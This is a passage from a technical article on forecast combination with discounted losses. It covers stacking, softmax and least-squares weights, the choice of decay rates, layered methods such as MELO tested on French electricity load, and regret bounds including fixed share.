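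Suppose the 1,000 periods contain the same age-weighted mix as the six-period record, with A ahead in 34% and B in 66%. The rescaled likelihood gives A's weight a standard deviation of 0.025 around 0.23, while counting only 39 observations gives a standard deviation of 0.13. If we add a prior that centres the log odds between the forecasters on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable weight for A, working in log odds, is 0.24 under the rescaled likelihood and 0.30 with 39 observations. The rescaling therefore removes nearly all of the protection the prior was meant to give against overreacting to a few recent losses.

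Replacing n with the effective sample size fixes this. The multiplier on each term becomes π_t × Σπ/Σπ², which for exponential decay in a long record is (1 + λ)λ^age, so the newest observation counts almost twice when λ is close to 1. Yao and colleagues note, when discussing samples that don't represent the population of interest, that reweighting reduces the effective sample size, but their time-series formula doesn't account for this. If losses are autocorrelated, the multiplier should be even smaller.

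### Discounted least squares

For point forecasts, the combination weights can come from a regression of the outcome on the forecasts. The modeller chooses an intercept a and weights w_1, …, w_K to minimise

Σ π_t (outcome_t − a − w_1 × forecast_{1,t} − … − w_K × forecast_{K,t})².

Clemen and Winkler (1986) suggested using fewer observations or weighting recent experience more heavily when forecast errors are not stationary. *Structural change and the combination of forecasts* (Diebold and Pauly, 1987) adapted regression weights, which were already in use, to relationships that change over time.

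Least squares takes account of everything that inverse-error weights ignore. The intercept removes a constant bias, such as an owner who always guesses three loaves too low, and the regression uses the correlations between forecasts. If there is no intercept and the weights must sum to one, the solution for two forecasters is

w_A = (L_B − C) / (L_A + L_B − 2C),

where C is the age-weighted average of the product of their errors. With C = 0, this is the inverse-error rule.

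C depends on the signs of A's and B's errors, so their squared errors alone don't determine it. If the signs are unrelated and C is zero, A's weight is 0.40. If A and B always miss in opposite directions, C is −2 and A's weight is 0.45. If they always miss in the same direction, C is 2 and A's weight falls to 0.02, because A's errors are then mostly larger copies of B's.

A slightly faster decay moves the weights outside the simplex. With λ = 0.7 and errors in the same direction, A's weight is −0.23 and B's is 1.23. Using only the last three periods gives weights of −1 and 2. This combination would have matched the outcome exactly in those periods, because A's errors were twice B's. In each of the first three periods it would have missed by 3, which is worse than either forecaster.

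Negative weights can be correct. If one forecaster reliably exaggerates another's errors, subtracting some of the first forecast corrects for them. But estimating that relationship takes a lot of data, and discounting reduces the data available. For a stationary process with independent errors, estimating K weights and an intercept raises the expected squared error by a fraction of roughly (K + 1)/n, where n is the effective number of losses. With λ = 0.95, this is about 10% for three forecasters and more than 50% for 20. Forecasts of the same quantity also tend to be highly correlated, and Weiss and colleagues warn that minor fluctuations in the sample can then cause major shifts in the weights.

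They recommend constrained least squares for this situation. It minimises the same sum of squares but requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. The fit to past data is worse, but in practice the forecasts are often better, especially when the individual forecasts are highly correlated. Constrained least squares is stacking with squared error in place of the log score, and a standard quadratic programming routine solves it.

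### Why the rules disagree

The table gives A's weight for the seventh period under several sets of age weights. It omits least squares because the weight that method gives A depends on the signs of the errors.

| Age weights | Inverse squared error | Softmax (summed) | Stacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Quadratic, γ = 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Exponential, λ = 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
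| Window of three | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 |

With equal age weights, the rules agree because the record is symmetrical. Otherwise they respond to different features of it. Inverse-error weights use the ratio of the average losses. A's squared error was always between a quarter of B's and four times B's, so A's share stays between 0.2 and 0.8 whatever the age weights. Softmax uses the total of the score gaps and has no such limits. Stacking picks the mixture that would have scored best, which is B alone if B did better in every period with nonzero weight.

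The amount of evidence affects only the softmax weights. Suppose we replace each of the six losses with ten copies that have the same age weight. The inverse-error and stacking weights don't change, because the averages are the same. In softmax, the log odds against A grow from 1.65 to 16.5, and A's weight falls below one in ten million. Doubling every age weight has a similar effect, cutting A's weight from 0.16 to 0.04. For the same reason, softmax gives A slightly less weight with the quadratic than with λ = 0.8, although the quadratic discounts more gently. The quadratic age weights add up to 5.1 and the exponential ones to 3.7, so more total evidence enters the exponent with the quadratic. Anyone who uses softmax with a shape other than exponential decay has to choose the scale of the age weights as well as the shape.

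The best weight depends on how likely the next period is to resemble the last three. Stacking in effect treats the age weights as probabilities, so its weight of 0.23 gives the pool the best expected log score if that chance is 66%. The softmax weight of 0.16 would be best at 70%, and the inverse-error weight of 0.40 at 56%. The choice among the three makes little difference at 66%, where the expected log score is −1.333 with stacking, −1.337 with softmax and −1.355 with inverse errors. Equal shares would score −1.386, the same as B alone. If the change is permanent, B alone scores best at −0.92, followed by softmax at −1.04, stacking at −1.11 and inverse errors at −1.28.

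The scores of real pools can vary just as little near the best weights. In the share-return study, equal weights on the three useful models scored almost as well as the optimal weights.

### Which rule suits which forecasters

For probability forecasts, stacking is a good default when the forecasters have different strengths and none is likely to be right about everything. It handles correlated forecasters well, since a near-duplicate adds nothing to the pool. If two forecasters are identical, the split of weight between them is undetermined, but every split gives the same combined forecast. Softmax suits the case Raftery and colleagues had in mind, where one model is close to correct at any given time and which model that is occasionally changes. It is also easier to run quickly, because it stores one number per forecaster and needs no optimisation. At the mill, computing time grew roughly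 in proportion to the number of models.

Inverse squared error is a poor basis for weighting probability forecasts because it ignores their spread. The negative log score can't replace squared error here, because a density can exceed one, which can make the loss negative and its inverse meaningless as a weight. A score that is never negative, such as the continuous ranked probability score, avoids this problem.

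For point forecasts, the choice between inverse errors and least squares depends mainly on the number of forecasters relative to the effective number of losses. With three forecasters and several hundred effective losses, least squares can use correlations and correct biases. With 40 effective losses, constrained least squares is safer. With dozens of forecasters, inverse errors may be the only one of these methods that doesn't mostly fit noise, though it helps to merge near-duplicates into one forecaster first.

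When there are many forecasters, softmax can also give the best one very little weight. Suppose the best of 2,048 models leads every other by 2 in log odds. With only one other model, that lead would earn it 88% of the weight. With 2,047 others, it gets 0.4%, because their small shares add up. It needs a lead of 7.6 to reach half the weight. A low discount factor prevents leads from growing that large, so the combination comes close to a plain average of all the models. Some users apply the recursion but forecast with only the highest-weighted model, which avoids this dilution but loses the benefit of combining.

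When the record is short, the rules that respond least to past losses are the safest. After six days at the bakery, inverse-error weighting still gave the owner a weight of 0.27, and a couple of lucky or unlucky days couldn't move any of the weights very far. Stacking on the same six days could easily give one forecaster all the weight. Anyone who prefers stacking can keep it stable with the Bayesian version, as long as the likelihood uses the effective number of losses, not the number of rows in the table.

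## Choosing the rate of decay

Every shape of decay has a setting that controls how quickly old losses lose influence, such as the window length or the discount factor λ. The best setting depends on how fast the expected gap between the forecasts' losses changes relative to the noise in the observed gap, which nobody observes directly.

If the expected gap moves by at most Δ per period, measured in standard deviations of the noise, the best window is of order Δ^(−2/3), which is 100 periods for Δ = 0.001 and 22 for Δ = 0.01. The exact length depends on the pattern of change. If the gap drifts in one direction by Δ each period, the windows with the lowest mean squared error are 126 and 27 periods long, and the best exponential weights have λ = 0.984 and λ = 0.93. If the gap instead takes random steps with a typical size of 0.01, the steps partly cancel, so the best λ is higher, at about 0.99.

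Moderate mistakes in the window length are tolerable. Under steady drift, a window twice as long as the best one raises the root mean squared error by 29%, and a window half as long raises it by 19%.

Estimating Δ and applying the formula seldom works, because detecting the drift takes too long. A regression of the gap on the date needs about 78 periods to detect a drift of 0.01 at two standard errors, and about 363 periods to detect one of 0.001. Each is roughly three times the length of the best window for that drift. Practical methods therefore compare decay rates by how well they perform, without estimating Δ.

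### One rate, fixed or tuned

Many forecasters adopt a published value of λ, such as the 0.99 from the steel mill, even though the same λ discounts past losses much faster in calendar time when losses are daily than when they are monthly.

The alternative is to tune λ in a back-test. Giraitis and colleagues do this for a single series, which can be the loss gap. For each candidate memory H, where λ = exp(−1/H) under exponential decay, they forecast every period from some starting date T₀ using only earlier values. They then choose the H that minimises

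Q(H) = Σ (gap_t − forecast_t(H))² / (T − T₀ + 1), summed over t from T₀ to T.

In a long record, forecasts with the tuned rate are provably as accurate as those with the best fixed rate, whether the mean is constant, follows a trend or a random walk, or broke recently. The tuned memory H moves toward the longest value allowed if the gap has a constant mean and independent noise, but it stays short however long the record becomes if the gap follows a random walk. In tests on 97 US macroeconomic series, forecasts with tuned rates performed well.

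Someone who cares about the combined forecast should instead score each λ by the loss of the combination it produces.

Tuning λ can also leak later data into a back-test. Suppose the baker tries ten values of λ on two years of data and reports the best value's average loss over those same two years. If all ten were equally good and their average losses had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the reported loss would be about 0.15 too low on average. Neighbouring values of λ produce similar forecasts, so the bias is usually smaller, but it still makes discounting look better than it is.

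One remedy is to choose λ on the early part of the record and report results only for the rest. Another is to choose λ again each period, using only the back-test errors known by then. This uses the whole record, but a choice based on the average of all past errors responds slowly if the best rate changes.

### A window that adapts to the data

Han and colleagues choose a window without tuning on past forecasts. Their algorithm compares averages over windows of different lengths and treats a difference between them as evidence of change only if it is too large to be noise.

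For each k, compute the average of the latest k losses, their standard deviation s_k, and a noise allowance. With one loss per period and k of at least 2, the allowance is

noise(k) = s_k √(2 log(2/δ) / k) + 8M log(2/δ) / (3(k − 1)),

where M is the range of possible losses and δ is a small probability of error. Then compare the average over k periods with the average over every shorter window i:

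bias(k) = the largest value, over i ≤ k, of |average_k − average_i| − noise(k) − noise(i), or zero if this is negative.

The chosen window minimises bias(k) + noise(k). If the losses are bounded and independent, its error is, with high probability, within a constant and a logarithmic factor of the best window's error. After a break, the algorithm does nearly as well as a method given the date of the break. Under bounded drift, its error is of order Δ^(1/3), and it does not need Δ as an input.

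The logarithmic factor matters in small samples. In the example with a break after 80 of 100 days, the latest 20 gaps average 0.5 and all 100 average −0.7, if both averages equal their expected values. Han and colleagues set δ to 0.1 and M to 0 in their experiments, which makes the allowance smaller than the theory requires. Even with these settings, the allowances are 1.09 for 20 days and 0.51 for 100. Their sum exceeds the 1.2 difference between the averages, so the algorithm treats the difference as noise and keeps all 100 days. With 50 independent gaps per day, the allowances shrink by a factor of seven and the algorithm chooses a window of about 25 days. The algorithm therefore suits the retailer with thousands of products better than the baker.

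The experiments used the algorithm to choose among candidate models every period, and compared it with fixed windows of 1 to 256 periods. One task was to estimate the weekly share of machine-learning preprints that concern deep learning, which drifted slowly over 200 weeks. The other was to predict the prices of apartments sold in Dubai over 192 months, where prices changed more abruptly. The mean squared errors (excess error × 1,000 for the preprints) were:

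| Data | Adaptive | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints | 2.4 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Apartments | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.091 | 0.095 |

The adaptive window avoided the worst choices on both datasets but was not the best on either. A fixed window of 16 periods matched it on both, although nobody could have known that in advance.

The algorithm should run on the loss gap between two forecasters. If it ran on each forecaster's losses separately, it might choose 20 days for the owner and 100 for the model, so the two averages would cover different days and a noisy month could count against only one of them. Han and colleagues also show for squared error that if one of the two models is nearly ideal, the expected extra loss from choosing the worse model falls in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of usable losses. They show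 that running the algorithm on each model separately can't achieve this.

With more than two forecasters, the method runs a knockout tournament of pairwise comparisons. This selects a single winner, so anyone who wants combination weights still needs another method.

### Averaging over windows

Averaging over many windows avoids having to choose a decay rate. Pesaran and Pick average one model's forecasts from windows of different lengths, which implies the logarithmic age weights described earlier. Compared with using the full sample of 100 observations, averaging over windows one observation apart raises the mean squared forecast error by less than 1% of the noise variance when there is no break. If the mean shifted by one noise standard deviation ten periods before the end, averaging lowers the error by about 31% of the noise variance.

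After that same break, the common discount factor λ = 0.95 does better than the average over windows by 16% of the noise variance, and λ = 0.99, also common, does worse by 20%. When the break is only a tenth of a standard deviation, the order reverses, but the differences are below 1%.

Estimating the date of the break and discarding everything before it is riskier. In simulations with breaks of up to 0.75 standard deviations, this approach had a higher error than averaging over windows, and the difference was 11% to 16% of the noise variance. It had a lower error only when the break was one standard deviation.

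Pesaran and Pick also forecast weekly returns on 20 share-index futures. Averaging forecasts over windows gave a root mean squared error about 3% below that of forecasts based on estimated breaks. It beat forecasts using λ = 0.95, λ = 0.99 or the full record by less than 0.5%, which is unsurprising because weekly returns are so noisy.

Equal averaging ignores how well each window has predicted. If short windows have predicted better for the past month, they should probably get more weight for a while.

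### Discounting in layers

Bernaciak and Griffin weight the discount factors by their recent performance, using the softmax rule in two layers. The first layer pools the forecasters once for each of 12 discount factors, ranging from 0.001 to 1. For factor λ_m, forecaster k's weight w_k(λ_m) is the softmax of the discounted log scores, as in the previous section.

Each pool produces a probability forecast every period, so its log scores can go in their own column of the loss table. The second layer applies the same formula to these columns, with another discount factor, α, to compute a weight v_m for each pool m. Forecaster k's final combination weight is the sum of v_m × w_k(λ_m) over the pools.

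In the six-period record, forecaster A did better in the first three periods and B in the last three. With only two pools, the λ = 1 pool gives A a weight of 0.50 for period 7 and the λ = 0.5 pool gives it 0.11. The λ = 0.5 pool scored slightly worse than the other in period 3 but much better in periods 5 and 6. With α = 0.9, its discounted lead is 1.60, which gives it 83% of the weight. A's final weight is 0.83 × 0.11 + 0.17 × 0.50 = 0.17.

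The second layer shifts weight toward fast pools after a change and back toward slow ones when conditions settle. The forecaster still has to choose α, but this choice matters less than choosing a single λ. As layers are added, the weights converge and the last layer's factor stops mattering.

In Bernaciak and Griffin's main simulation, 20 forecasters predict a series whose level jumps between −1, 0 and 1 at irregular times over about 2,000 periods. Each forecaster uses the correct model except that it assumes a constant level, and the assumed levels are evenly spaced from −2 to 2. Bayesian model averaging had a mean log score of −4.34 because it soon put nearly all its weight on one forecaster. Bernaciak and Griffin chose the discount factors using only the first 250 periods. One layer of discounting scored −0.50 and two layers scored −0.42, a difference equivalent to about 8% more probability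 density on the typical outcome. The standard deviation across ten runs was about 0.02.

Part of the improvement over Bayesian model averaging comes from the constant c in the recursion. With λ = 1 and c = 10^−20, the recursion differed from Bayesian model averaging only in c, and it scored −0.80.

The currency test used monthly returns on the major currencies against the dollar from 1989 to 2020, with the first ten years kept for calibration. One set of 32 models used only interest-rate differences between countries as an economic predictor. The other had 2,048 models that also drew on share prices, gold and long-term interest rates. This table gives the mean log scores for different values of the factor the user must set, which is λ for one layer and α for two:

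| Factor | Simulation, one layer | Simulation, two | 32 models, one layer | 32 models, two | 2,048 models, one layer | 2,048 models, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.70 | −0.43 | 22.04 | 22.13 | 22.07 | 22.30 |
| 0.9 | −0.63 | −0.42 | 22.11 | 22.16 | 22.17 | 22.36 |
| 0.8 | −0.54 | −0.42 | 22.08 | 22.15 | 22.22 | 22.37 |
| 0.7 | −0.50 | −0.42 | 22.01 | 22.13 | 22.18 | 22.35 |

In each of the three settings, every two-layer score in the table is better than every one-layer score. The advantage is small with 32 models and larger with 2,048. With 32 models, a plain average of the four models with the best recent scores got 22.10. The random walk scored 21.77. Calibrating α on the first ten years gave 0.8 for the 32-model set, which scored only 0.01 worse than the best α chosen in hindsight.

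Most of the gain comes from the second discount factor, α. With α = 1, where each pool is evaluated on its entire history, two layers scored −0.49 in the simulation and 22.04 and 22.17 in the currency tests, no better than a well-chosen single λ. Averaging the rates also did better than selecting one. In the simulation, selecting the pool with the best discounted score gave −0.49 after calibration.

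The simulation's conditions were favourable because there was always a forecaster that was nearly right. Every layer produces a weighted average of the original forecasts, so the method can't correct an error they all share. It did poorly when forecasting US inflation with four models that were sometimes all biased.

### Many rates for point forecasts

*Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (Wang, Goude and Yao, 2026) proposes MELO, a method that handles errors shared by all the forecasters. It replaces the pools in the first layer with discounted least squares, with one regression for each discount factor. If every forecast is suddenly 5,000 megawatts too high, the regression's intercept can correct for the error.

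For a single rate, they bound the total squared error over T periods. It exceeds that of any slowly moving set of regression coefficients by terms proportional to

dT/h + hP_T,

where h = 1/(1 − λ) is the memory, d is the number of coefficients, and P_T is the total distance that the moving coefficients travel. The first term is the cost of estimating d coefficients from about h periods of data, and the second is the cost of lagging behind them. The sum is smallest at h = √(dT/P_T), so the best memory halves if the coefficients travel four times as far. As with Δ, nobody knows P_T beforehand. The bound also requires the estimated coefficients to stay bounded, and in the electricity test the combination weights did.

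MELO therefore runs 15 discount factors from 0.95 to 0.9998, with memories spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 20 to 5,000 periods, plus one regression without discounting. These 16 corrected forecasts compete with the original forecasts in a second layer, which uses an aggregation rule with a regret bound called MLpol. Each candidate keeps a running total of

2 × (combined forecast − outcome) × (combined forecast − candidate's forecast).

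One rule with no rate to tune gives each candidate a weight proportional to its total past gains, or no weight if that total is negative. If the combined forecast is 52 and the outcome is 50, a candidate that forecast 49 gains 2 × (52 − 50) × (52 − 49) = 12, because moving the combined forecast toward 49 would have reduced the error. A candidate that forecast 55 loses 12.

#### Electricity load through the lockdown

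The main test forecasts France's average electricity load one day ahead from January 2019 to mid-January 2021. Seven forecasters, ranging from yesterday's load to tree ensembles and neural networks, learned from 2012–2018 data and then stayed fixed. The first COVID-19 lockdown, from 17 March to 11 May 2020, cut demand within days. All methods used actual temperatures, so errors in weather forecasts play no part. The root mean squared errors in megawatts were:

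| Method | Before lockdown (441 days) | Lockdown (56) | After (249) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single forecaster | 947 | 3,201 | 1,076 | 1,298 |
| MLpol on the seven forecasters | 691 | 2,453 | 907 | 1,004 |
| Regression, no discounting | 737 | 3,212 | 879 | 1,163 |
| Regression, λ = 0.9998 | 669 | 1,446 | 575 | 730 |
| Regression, λ = 0.9986 | 658 | 1,168 | 585 | 688 |
| Regression, λ = 0.9773 | 711 | 999 | 659 | 720 |
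| Regression, λ = 0.95 | 738 | 1,038 | 696 | 751 |
| MLpol on the 16 regressions | 654 | 1,074 | 584 | 673 |
| MELO (regressions and forecasters) | 623 | 1,086 | 579 | 656 |

MELO's overall error was 34.7% lower than that of MLpol run on the seven forecasters alone. In terms of squared error, 63% of this reduction came from the 56 days of lockdown and only 9% from the 441 days before it, though MELO's error was still 9.8% lower in that earlier period. In 2018, a year without a major disruption, its error was 4.0% lower, but this figure is slightly flattering because Wang and colleagues had used that year to tune one of the method's settings.

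The single-rate rows suggest that discounting at all mattered far more than choosing exactly the right rate. Each of the 15 discounted regressions had a lower overall error than MLpol on the original forecasters. The undiscounted regression did worse than MLpol, so an intercept and unrestricted weights were not enough on their own to beat it. Among the eight discounted regressions with λ from 0.9930 to 0.9996, the overall errors differed by little more than 2%.

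Running all the rates reduced the error by a further 4.6% compared with the best single rate chosen in hindsight, but a bootstrap interval for this difference just includes zero. A forecaster without hindsight would probably gain more, because the best factor changed from 0.9990 before the lockdown to 0.9773 during it and 0.9997 afterwards. During the lockdown, MELO's error was 9% higher than that of the best rate because it spread its weight across the rates. The weights still adapted to the lockdown. The share held by the five trained forecasters fell from 41% to 2%, and 44% went to regressions with λ below 0.99.

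The factors in the table do more than set a rate of exponential decay. Each day, the method also adds a little to the estimated uncertainty of the regression coefficients, in proportion to 1 − λ, so that new data can move them further. This almost certainly explains most of the improvement from λ = 0.9998, which cut the lockdown error by more than half compared with no discounting, even though after 746 days it still gives the first day 86% as much weight as the last. Wang and colleagues warn that the memory lengths are nominal. Anyone who copies the grid but uses plain discounting should include faster rates.

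The size of that daily addition was tuned on 2018 forecasts from models trained only on earlier years, without using the test period. Choosing the value on the test period would have lowered the error by only 0.16%. Tuning on forecasts for years the models had already trained on led to the smallest addition available, because errors on training data change too little to show how much adaptation a forecaster needs.

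Two other tests limit how far the result generalises. MELO improved on MLpol without regressions by only 0.30% on a weather dataset and 0.24% on a food-delivery dataset. The forecasters' errors had average correlations of 0.97 and 0.98 on these datasets, compared with 0.43 for the French forecasters, so reweighting could not help much. The French gain was positive for all 127 possible subsets of the seven forecasters, so it didn't depend on a particular set.

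Wang and colleagues replaced the regressions with three kinds of adaptive Kalman filter, which adjust how fast the coefficients may change as errors arrive, but MELO's overall error was 4% to 9% lower than the filters'. Retraining on all the data each day didn't solve the problem of adapting to change either. TabICL, a pretrained model for tables of data, received the full history every day and still had an error of 2,944 megawatts in the lockdown.

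### A default procedure

These results favour running several rates at once over searching for the best one. For most forecasters, six or seven rates are enough. Memories of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 periods correspond to λ = 0.9, 0.95, 0.975, 0.9875, 0.994 and 0.997, and a pool without discounting covers the case where nothing changes. Because each memory is twice the previous one, the best memory within that range is at most a factor of √2 from one on the list. Under steady drift, using the nearest listed memory instead of the best one raises the root mean squared error of the estimated gap by no more than about 7%. The longest memories add little until the record is at least that long.

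Each rate then gets its own combination weights from whichever rule suits the forecasters, and its combined forecast becomes a new column in the loss table. For probability forecasts, the second layer can be a softmax of discounted log scores with α = 0.9, which came within 0.01 of the best in all three of Bernaciak and Griffin's settings above. This choice does little harm if the rates perform almost equally, because a steady advantage of 0.01 per period gives the better of two pools only 52% of the weight, which is close to a plain average over rates. For point forecasts, MLpol removes the need to choose a scale for the losses. The original forecasters should also be candidates in the second layer, because adding them lowered the French error from 673 to 656.

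The extra computation is small. MELO's 23 candidates took less than ten seconds for the whole 746-day test on a desktop computer.

A forecaster who can use only one rate can choose it with a back-test that scores the combined forecast, then evaluate it on later data. With only a few dozen losses, the back-test can't distinguish the rates, so an equal average over a few windows is safer than the rate that scored best. The forecaster should fix the list of rates and α before looking at the evaluation period, since changing them afterwards lets the evaluation data influence the choice.

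## Methods with guarantees when nothing is assumed stable

A back-test shows which decay rate worked on past data, but it doesn't guarantee that the rate will keep working. Online learning, the branch of machine learning that studies predictions made one at a time, has theorems that hold however the outcomes are generated. The process may be stable or drifting, or an opponent may pick each outcome to make the combined forecast as inaccurate as possible.

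No method can guarantee a small loss when nothing is assumed stable. If all the forecasters do badly, the combined forecast's loss can be arbitrarily high, as Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I*. The theorems therefore bound the regret, which is the combined forecast's total loss minus that of a benchmark chosen with hindsight.

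### Regret against the best single forecaster

The simplest benchmark is the forecaster with the lowest total loss over the whole record. Exponential weighting aims to do nearly as well by giving each forecaster a weight proportional to exp(−η × total past loss), where the learning rate η sets how strongly the weights react to past loss. With the log score and η = 1, this is the softmax rule without discounting, which is also Bayesian model averaging with equal starting weights. With K forecasters, its total log loss exceeds the best forecaster's by at most ln K, however long the record.

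*Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) gives a one-line proof. The product of the pool's densities over all T periods equals the plain average of the K forecasters' own products. That average is at least 1/K times the largest product, so the pool's total log loss exceeds the best forecaster's by at most ln K. For ten forecasters, that is at most 2.30 in total, or 0.0023 per period over 1,000 periods.

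Exponential weights also can't beat the best forecaster's total log score, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. Suppose that in each period one of two forecasters gives the outcome a density of 1.0 and the other gives 0.1, and that they swap every period. Each has an average log score of −1.15. An equal pool would have a density of 0.55 every period and score −0.60, but exponential weights score −1.15, because whenever they favour one forecaster, it is the one about to do worse. The best fixed pool is therefore a harder benchmark than the best forecaster. *AdaWeather* (Dhanuka, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a method whose regret against the best fixed pool, measured by the continuous ranked probability score, grows only in proportion to ln T, provided that the outcomes stay within a known range.

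Regret bounds that don't grow with T need a loss with enough curvature, such as the log score. For absolute error, the best general bound grows with the square root of T. If no loss exceeds M, exponential weights with the best η have a regret of at most M√(T ln K / 2), or an average of 3.4% of M per period for ten forecasters and 1,000 periods. The best η depends on T and M, and Pfitzner and colleagues note that forecasters often know neither in advance.

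### The same bound for discounted losses

If a different forecaster becomes best halfway through the record, doing nearly as well as the best overall is a modest achievement. Discounting the regret makes the benchmark more demanding. Let D_k be the pool's discounted excess loss over forecaster k, which starts at zero and changes every period by

new D_k = λ × old D_k + (pool's log loss − forecaster k's log loss).

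The recursion of Raftery and colleagues with c = 0 keeps every D_k at or below ln K, whatever happens.

To prove it, note that the recursion multiplies each weight by the forecaster's density and raises the result to the power λ. Applied period after period, this makes w_k proportional to exp(λ × old D_k), since the pool's own losses add the same amount to every D_k and cancel. Under the log score, exp(pool's loss − forecaster k's loss) is the forecaster's density divided by the pool's. So

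average of exp(new D_k) = average of [exp(λ × old D_k) × p_k / pool's density],

where the average runs over the K forecasters. The pool's density is itself the average of the p_k weighted by exp(λ × old D_k), so the densities cancel and leave

average of exp(new D_k) = average of exp(old D_k)^λ ≤ [average of exp(old D_k)]^λ.

The inequality holds because x^λ is concave when λ is at most 1, so the average of x^λ is at most the average of x raised to the power λ. At the start every D_k is zero and the average is 1. Raising a number no greater than 1 to the power λ gives a number no greater than 1, so the average never rises above 1. If K positive numbers average at most 1, none of them exceeds K, so no D_k exceeds ln K.

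In a long record the age weights add up to 1/(1 − λ), so the age-weighted average excess is at most (1 − λ) ln K per period. For λ = 0.95 and ten forecasters this limit is 0.115, which means the age-weighted geometric mean of the pool's densities is at least 89% of the mean for the forecaster with the best discounted record. With λ = 0.99 the limit falls to 0.023, but the benchmark responds more slowly to change. With 2,048 models and λ = 0.8, as in one of the currency tests, the limit is 1.5. That would allow the pool's mean density to be only 22% of the best model's, so the guarantee explains little of the good results in that test.

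The result comes from *Prediction with Expert Advice under Discounted Loss* (Chernov and Zhdanov, 2010), which proves it for a wider class of losses. The paper mistakenly calls x^λ convex; the inequality requires it to be concave. The theorem also lets the discount factor change every period. If a tram stop opens outside the bakery, the baker can use λ = 0.5 for that evening, which halves the log odds between every pair of forecasters, and the limit is still ln K.

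Changing factors also extend the result to age weights that grow linearly, like the baker's weights of 1 to 6. Multiplying the old total by t/(t+1) on the evening of day t reproduces these weights. The average excess is then at most 2 ln K/(T+1), or 0.046 for ten forecasters after 100 days. The quadratic shape can't be reproduced this way, because the relative weights of two old losses change as the record grows.

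The proof covers the recursion but not the summed formula, which gives the newest log score a weight of 1 instead of λ. Suppose A's log score has been 3 higher than B's in every period for a long time, and then A gives the outcome a density of almost zero. The pool's discounted excess loss over B is then about 0 with the recursion. With the summed formula it is about 3 for any λ, well above the proven bound of ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

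For bounded losses without enough curvature, the discounted bound is again weaker. In *Online Portfolio Hedging with the Weak Aggregating Algorithm*, Al-baghdadi, Kalnishkan and colleagues (2022) bound the discounted excess loss by L√(ln K / (2(1 − λ))), where L is the largest possible difference between two forecasters' losses in one period. With λ = 0.95 and K = 10 forecasters, the bound averages 24% of L per period. Reducing it to 5% requires λ of about 0.998, a memory of about 460 periods. They note that the bound is informative only if 1 − λ is much smaller than 2/ln K.

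### Fixed share

In Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, the benchmark is a sequence of forecasters, such as the owner for the first 80 days and the model after that. Their algorithm, fixed share, updates the weights by Bayes' rule and then makes each forecaster give away a small fraction ρ of its weight, split equally among the others:

next w_k = (1 − ρ) × u_k + ρ × (1 − u_k)/(K − 1),

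where u_k is the weight after Bayes' rule. Some versions, including the one in Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation*, divide the collected weight among all K forecasters, so their sharing rate is K/(K − 1) times ρ for the same result.

The mixing step keeps every weight at or above ρ/(K − 1), so a forecaster can recover quickly from a bad spell. Suppose A's log score is 0.5 higher than B's in each of 200 periods, and then B's is 0.5 higher in each of the next 200. Without discounting or sharing, A's lead in log odds grows to 100, and B needs all of the next 200 periods to draw level. With ρ = 0.01, B's weight settles at 2.5% during the bad spell and passes 50% seven periods after the reversal.

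The guarantee follows from the same argument as the ln K bound, applied to sequences. Give each possible sequence of forecasters a starting probability as if the first were drawn at random and each later period brought a switch with probability ρ, all the other forecasters being equally likely to take over. Koolen and de Rooij show that fixed share makes the same forecasts as a Bayesian average over all K^T sequences, although it stores only K weights. The excess log loss over any one sequence is then at most minus the logarithm of that sequence's starting probability. For a benchmark that switches m times, this is

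ln K + m ln(K − 1) + m ln(1/ρ) + (T − 1 − m) ln(1/(1 − ρ)).

The first two terms arise from not knowing which forecast is best at the start and which becomes best at each switch, and the other two from not knowing when the switches happen. With ten forecasters, 1,000 periods and five switches, the best ρ is 0.005 and the limit is 45. Setting ρ ten times too high raises the limit to 79, and setting it ten times too low raises the limit to 52.

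Koolen and de Rooij point out that a poorly chosen constant ρ adds excess loss in proportion to T, and that this excess keeps growing with T even if the switches have stopped. A sharing rate that falls over time addresses both problems. One version in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* (Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues, 2016) collects 1/t of the total weight before period t and divides it equally among all K forecasters. On any stretch of periods ending at t, its excess loss over any single forecaster is at most ln K + ln t. Five switches divide the record into six stretches, so the total excess is at most 6 × (ln 10 + ln 1000), or about 55. This bound is ten higher than with the best constant rate, but the method doesn't require knowing the number of switches. The paper also proves that no algorithm can improve on fixed share for this kind of guarantee, because any other algorithm's worst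 case is at least as bad as that of some version of fixed share.

Discounting multiplies every lead in log odds by λ each period, so the influence of an old loss depends only on its age. Under fixed share, a lead hardly shrinks while the two forecasters have similar weights, but shrinks quickly when one weight is close to the minimum. An old loss can therefore keep nearly all its influence for a long time or lose it quickly, depending on the weights, and no sequence of age weights reproduces this. The constant c in the recursion, which also sets a minimum weight, makes the recursion a mixture of the two methods.

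### Dynamic regret

Dynamic regret is regret measured against a benchmark that may change from period to period. For example, fixed share uses a benchmark that switches between forecasters, and MELO's bound uses one whose regression coefficients move slowly.

Discounted regret compares the pool with one fixed forecaster at a time, and *Discounted Adaptive Online Learning* (2024) calls it theoretically "incomparable" with dynamic regret. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Regret via Discounted-to-Dynamic Reduction*, build on an exact identity that connects the two, which they credit to Ahn and colleagues. Writing D for the pool's discounted excess over whichever forecaster is the benchmark at the time, the identity says that the total excess over a changing benchmark equals

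(1 − λ) × (sum of D over all periods) + λ × (final D) + λ × (sum of the newcomers' deficits).

A newcomer's deficit is the amount by which its discounted total loss exceeds its predecessor's when it takes over. Since no D exceeds ln K, the first two terms are at most (1 − λ)T ln K + λ ln K. A longer memory reduces the first term but increases the deficits, because old losses are discounted less.

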